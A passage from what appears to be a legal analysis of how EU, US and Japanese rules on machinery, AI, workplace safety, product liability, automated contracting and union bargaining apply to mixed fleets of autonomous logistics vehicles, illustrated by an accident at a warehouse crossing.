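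The Machinery Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A camera that keeps learning to recognise people while it works clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether the term covers a camera that learned in the factory and no longer changes. The condition about safety functions matters even more for logistics. If a conventional scanner protects people, a fleet can learn by trial and error which vehicle goes first at a crossing, and this needs no outside assessment as long as right of way isn't counted as a safety function.

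In *Joint industry position*, manufacturers' associations asked the Commission to postpone the outside assessment by at least 24 months, but the Omnibus changed neither that requirement nor the date in January 2027. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* points out that the Regulation's safety requirements apply in full even though there are no harmonised standards on AI under it yet. Manufacturers therefore have to work out for themselves how to meet those requirements.

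The Regulation also requires records that would help after an accident. Every machine must collect evidence of interventions in its software and changes to the software or its configuration. If somebody altered the one-second limit in maker A's right-of-way rule, the vehicle would have to record it. Makers must also enable a log of interventions and of safety software versions uploaded after the sale, for five years after each upload. Self-evolving or similarly autonomous systems must also record their software's safety-related decisions and keep the data for one year.

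The Regulation doesn't specify how long a machine must keep its evidence of software changes. The five-year log and the one-year data are kept "exclusively" to show a national authority, on request, that the machine complies, and the Regulation gives injured workers no right to see them. Industry finds the rules on recording software changes unclear. CECIMO, the European machine-tool association, objected in its *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (January 2026) that relevant standards weren't expected until late that year.

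### Is a mixed fleet one machine?

Under the Machinery Regulation, several machines form an assembly, which counts as one machine, if they are arranged and controlled to work as "an integral whole" towards the same end. The assembly's maker must assess the risks that arise from interactions between its parts, and its safety controls must work coherently across the whole. If the vehicles at the crossing are an assembly, its maker therefore had a legal duty to compare A's rule with B's. That duty largely doesn't apply if they are separate machines.

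The Commission's *Guide to application of the Machinery Directive*, written for the old law, sets three conditions for an assembly: the units must have a common function, each must directly affect how the others work, and they must share a control system. A fleet under a VDA 5050 master control easily meets the third condition. A fleet whose vehicles negotiate with each other might not, because its control consists of rules on many separate vehicles.

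The Regulation doesn't mention a requirement for a single controller, and shared right-of-way rules can make vehicles work as a whole. It therefore seems better to read the Regulation as covering a fleet whose vehicles negotiate with each other. Exempting such a fleet would be odd, since its interactions are the hardest to predict. No court can have confirmed this reading before the Regulation applies. *Viele Akteure, ein Ziel*, an article on the old directive by the safety equipment maker Schmersal, treats a driverless transport system as an assembly and adds that suppliers mostly deliver the vehicles as partly completed machinery.

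The supplier of partly completed machinery must provide instructions for assembling it safely and a declaration of which requirements it already meets. How the fleet was put together determines who then has to complete the machine and take responsibility for the result.

| How the fleet came about | Likely manufacturer of the whole |
|---|---|
| An integrator sells a finished system under its own name | The integrator |
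| The operating company buys vehicles and links them for its own use | The operating company |
| Someone adds another maker's vehicles to an existing system | Whoever adds them, if this is a "substantial modification" |

A company that builds a machine for its own use has a manufacturer's duties (second row), which may surprise logistics firms that think of themselves as customers. These duties include the risk assessment, the technical file and the CE marking, by which a manufacturer declares that a machine meets EU rules.

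The third row is harder to apply. A modification can be purely digital, but it is substantial only if the original maker didn't plan for it and it creates a hazard or increases a risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or new measures for stability or strength. Suppose the logistics firm cuts maker A's waiting time from one second to half a second. This could cause more misunderstandings, but the remedy is to restore the original time, not to add a guard or strengthen the frame. The firm could therefore make the crossing more dangerous without becoming its manufacturer.

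Even if the fleet isn't one machine, each maker has duties that extend beyond its own vehicle. A machine must not become hazardous when another device is connected to it or when a wireless link in its control system fails. Maker A's rule that silence counts as consent looks hard to defend on the second point, because a lost radio message has the same effect as permission, even in a fleet with no vehicles from maker B.

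### The employer's duties

Operating companies have duties as employers in addition to any they have as manufacturers. Under the EU's 1989 framework directive on safety at work, an employer must assess risks, prevent them and train its staff. If several employers share a workplace, they must cooperate, coordinate their precautions and inform one another of risks. At the crossing, this duty would apply to both the logistics firm and its client, and would clearly include telling each other about the four emergency stops in two weeks.

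A separate directive requires an inspection of work equipment after installation if safety depends on how it is installed. That inspection is a sensible time to test A's and B's vehicles together. *Checkliste Fahrerlose Transportsysteme*, from the Austrian accident insurer AUVA, has operating companies check whether their hazard assessment covers the vehicles and charging stations, and whether they regularly retrain operators and maintenance staff.

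These duties are broad enough to cover a bad interaction that the Machinery Regulation does not, but they can be hard to meet in practice. An employer may have no access to the vehicles' rules and no specialist who could compare them, so it should require its suppliers to provide both before it signs the contract.

### When is a logistics controller high-risk AI?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A shortest-queue rule probably isn't an AI system under the Act, because people wrote the rule and the software only carries it out. A neural network that ranks robots by priority is an AI system, but not automatically a high-risk one. A logistics controller can become high-risk in two ways.

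An AI system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, and product law requires an outside assessment. Under the Omnibus, software used only for purposes such as performance optimisation or convenience isn't a safety component unless its failure would endanger people's health or safety. A program that only decides which pallet goes first would not normally be a safety component. One that keeps vehicles away from a walkway probably is, but it is high-risk only if an outside assessment is compulsory.

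The Omnibus moves the Machinery Regulation to a different list in the AI Act, so only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to AI of this kind. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and incident reporting. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

The rules that the Commission must carry over mostly concern manufacturers. They leave out Article 26, which requires a company that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For companies with AI-controlled vehicles, that duty will therefore have to come from workplace law.

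#### Software that assigns work to people

The other way a system can be high-risk is through its use in employment. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists employment among the fields where the high-risk rules apply from December 2027. A system is normally high-risk if a company uses it to allocate tasks according to workers' individual behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate their performance. There are exceptions for minor tasks, but not for systems that profile people.

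Suppose the pallets in a warehouse bid for human pickers. If each pallet's agent chooses the nearest free picker, the system may fall outside the category, since a position on the floor isn't obviously behaviour or a personal trait. It falls inside if the agents choose the pickers who worked fastest last week, or if the company uses the logs to compare pickers. The special treatment of machinery doesn't apply here, because it covers only AI that is high-risk as part of a product. A system that assigns work only to machines isn't in this category, even if it always puts small customers last.

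Article 14 sets out what human oversight of a high-risk system means. The provider must design the system so that the people who oversee it can, as far as is appropriate:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when something is wrong;
- remain aware that they may trust it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- stop it in a safe state.

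These are good requirements, and they don't oblige anyone to approve each assignment. Where pallets negotiate, a reasonable way to apply the requirements would be to let the supervisor inspect patterns, such as who keeps getting the heavy loads, and change the assignment rule.

Article 14 also refers to "the AI system" in the singular, so if the agents come from three suppliers, it matters whether the law treats them as one system or three. Each supplier could provide a good stop button and clear explanations for its own agents, while nobody could explain why one picker walked 25 kilometres in a shift. The Act requires a provider to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its components, but this helps only once somebody has accepted the role of provider for the whole system.

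The employer must keep the system's logs for at least six months and inform affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work. Under the Omnibus, a model that was on the market before the duties begin is exempt from them until its design changes significantly, and the supplier can sell further units of it.

### What an injured person can claim

The rules so far are mainly about prevention. Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive, applies after an injury and makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, even if they were not careless. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, so most vehicles now in operation remain under the 1985 rules.

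Software now expressly counts as a product, whether it runs on a vehicle or on a distant server, unless it is free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The integrator's program that linked the vehicles could therefore itself be a defective product. The directive covers injury and property damage, except damage to property used only for business. The worker can therefore claim for the broken foot, but the client can't use this directive to claim for the damaged pump housings.

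A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. When judges decide this, they must consider the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to connect to it. They also consider whether the product can keep learning after it is sold. At the crossing, it therefore isn't enough for maker A to prove that its vehicles work among themselves if it sold them for use with other makers' vehicles.

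The worker still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but gets help with this:

1. Once the worker has shown that the claim is plausible, the court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product is defective.
2. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. The worker could use maker A's treatment of lost messages in this way.
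3. If the case is so complex that proof is still excessively difficult, the worker need only show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely.

Defendants can rebut all these presumptions. The disclosure rules also cover only evidence that the defendant has. At the crossing, the record of the four earlier stops belongs to the operating company, which may not be a manufacturer and so may not be a defendant under the directive. The worker would then need national rules to obtain the record.

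If several manufacturers are liable for the same harm, each is liable for all of it, which largely solves the problem of many hands for the victim. If the damages are €40,000, the worker can collect the full amount from maker A, which must then try to recover shares from maker B and the integrator. The client's loose crates don't reduce what the manufacturers owe, though the worker's own carelessness might.

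This rule applies only if at least one product is legally defective. If the evidence suggests that either A's vehicle or B's was defective but doesn't show which, a court may decide that a defect isn't "likely" enough in either one. The presumptions apply to each product separately, not to a combination. National law may fill this gap, and it also governs claims against a careless operating company. In 2025, the Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI liability directive. In Germany, an injured employee usually can't sue their own employer and receives payments from statutory accident insurance instead, but the insurer may seek to recover the money from the manufacturers.

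### Deals made by negotiating agents

When the pump housings' agent awards the milling to machine 2 in the same factory, the result isn't a legal contract, although engineers call it one, because a company can't make a contract with itself. Contract law becomes relevant when the agent for a shipper's container accepts a bid from another company's truck.

The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), which a United Nations commission drafted for countries to adopt, offers rules for contracts made by automated systems. A contract isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed it. If the parties have agreed on how to attribute an automated action, that agreement applies. Otherwise, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system to take such actions. The truck's agent has no legal personality, and the haulier can't avoid the contract by blaming the agent.

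Under an optional rule, a shipper can't rely on an offer from a haulier's software if the haulier couldn't reasonably have expected it and the shipper knew this or should have known. This protects the haulier from an obvious error, such as when the software misreads a fuel price and offers to carry a container for €12 instead of €120. It doesn't protect the haulier from a bid of €95 that turns out to be a bad one.

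Establishing what the shipper "knew" is harder if it also contracted through a program. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault on a currency exchange, one trader's program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate, and the exchange reversed the trades. The majority looked at what the programmer knew or believed from when he wrote the program up to the time of the contract. Since he hadn't set out to exploit a mistake, the trades stood. Lord Mance dissented, reasoning that any reasonable trader who saw such prices would have recognised a fundamental error.

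The majority's approach gives companies certainty and works for programs that follow fixed rules. It would be much harder to apply to agents based on language models, because their programmers may have no idea what terms the agents will propose. Under Lord Mance's approach, the court considers what a person would have thought on seeing the deal. This suits such agents better but makes fast automated trade less secure.

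Most countries have not enacted the Model Law. Nearly all US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person was aware of it. Neither text covers chains of deals in much detail. If a truck cancels a booking on which five others depend, each contract still has two identifiable parties, but the loss may fall on a company that had no contract with the haulier. Companies that join such a market should agree in advance on price limits, a period for cancelling errors and a rule for losses that spread from one contract to others.

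### The United States and Japan

The United States has no general equivalent of the Machinery Regulation. Its Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 puts the main duty on the employer, who must keep the workplace free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious harm. The federal agency OSHA has no standard specifically for robots, although its rules on aisles and industrial trucks may apply.

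Consensus standards, written by industry committees, fill much of the gap. They are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. ANSI/ITSDF B56.5 covers guided industrial vehicles, and R15.08 covers mobile robots. R15.08 has a separate part on integrating robots into a system, so someone following it has to consider the system as a whole. If a company ignores such a standard, inspectors and injured workers can use that as good evidence that it should have known of the danger.

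OSHA can hold several employers at one site responsible, including the one that created a hazard and the one whose staff it endangered. This works best where a specific standard applies. Under the general duty, OSHA normally cites a company only if its own employees were at risk. If the person injured at the crossing works for the client, the client may therefore face a citation while the logistics firm, whose vehicles braked, doesn't.

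Injured American workers usually receive workers' compensation and can't sue their employer for negligence, so they sue other companies, such as the makers and the integrator. Product liability is mostly state law. In many states, the worker must show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. That is easy here because maker A could have required explicit consent. The maker of a sound component generally isn't liable for the complete system unless it took a substantial part in integrating the component and thereby helped cause the defect.

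Many states also limit some or all defendants' liability to their own share of the blame. Suppose the damages are $40,000, and a jury assigns 60 per cent of the blame to an integrator that has since gone bankrupt. In a state where every defendant pays only its share, the worker collects $16,000. Under the EU directive, the remaining liable manufacturers would owe the full amount. However, American courts have long given claimants broad access to the other side's documents, while European law is only now moving in that direction.

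Japan also relies mainly on the employer. Its safety ordinance requires fences or similar measures around industrial robots if contact could endanger workers. Since 2013, official guidance has allowed companies to omit the fence if a risk assessment finds no danger. The ordinance defines an industrial robot by its moving arm, so a simple transport vehicle falls under more general duties.

The Japanese rule that best fits the crossing comes from the Industrial Safety and Health Act and is not specific to robots. When a manufacturer has contractors working alongside its own staff in one factory, it must arrange communication and coordination between them. The client would therefore have had to bring the companies together. The law gives one company a clear duty to coordinate, but that company may not be the one that understands the vehicles' software.

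Japan's Product Liability Act of 1994 covers movable goods. Faulty software in a vehicle can make the vehicle defective, but software supplied separately isn't a product under the Act. The integrator's linking program might therefore escape strict liability in Japan, unlike in the EU. Japan's AI law of 2025 mainly promotes development and has no penalties, so it adds nothing comparable to the EU's duties for high-risk systems.

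### Limits that unions negotiate

Union contracts set some of the firmest limits on automation. After a three-day strike in October 2024, dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts reached a six-year agreement with port employers that runs until September 2030. It continues an earlier ban on fully automated terminals and equipment, which the previous contract defined as "devoid of human interaction". Employers can introduce partly automated equipment but must agree on staffing and job protection with the union, the International Longshoremen's Association.

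On the West Coast, the dockworkers' union accepted automation in 2008 in return for benefits that included maintenance work on the new machines. Terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach have since introduced driverless equipment. Both coasts have access to the technology, so the difference in how much work people still do comes largely from bargaining.

A ban on equipment without human interaction protects jobs more reliably than it protects oversight. The remote-controlled cranes at Altenwerder would probably comply, because a driver still guides the load, but so might a fleet whose vehicles coordinate everything among themselves while one person clears stoppages with a click. Unions that also want to protect human control would have to bargain over what that person can see and change, and how many vehicles they supervise.

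German works councils can't veto automation as such, but an employer needs their agreement, or a ruling by an arbitration board, before it uses technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The logs that would explain an accident at a crossing often allow such monitoring, because they record who cleared which stop and how quickly. A works council therefore has good reason to resist a permanent record of every click. One workable compromise is to keep the complete log for a fixed period, allow access only after an accident or a near miss, and prohibit its use for comparing employees.
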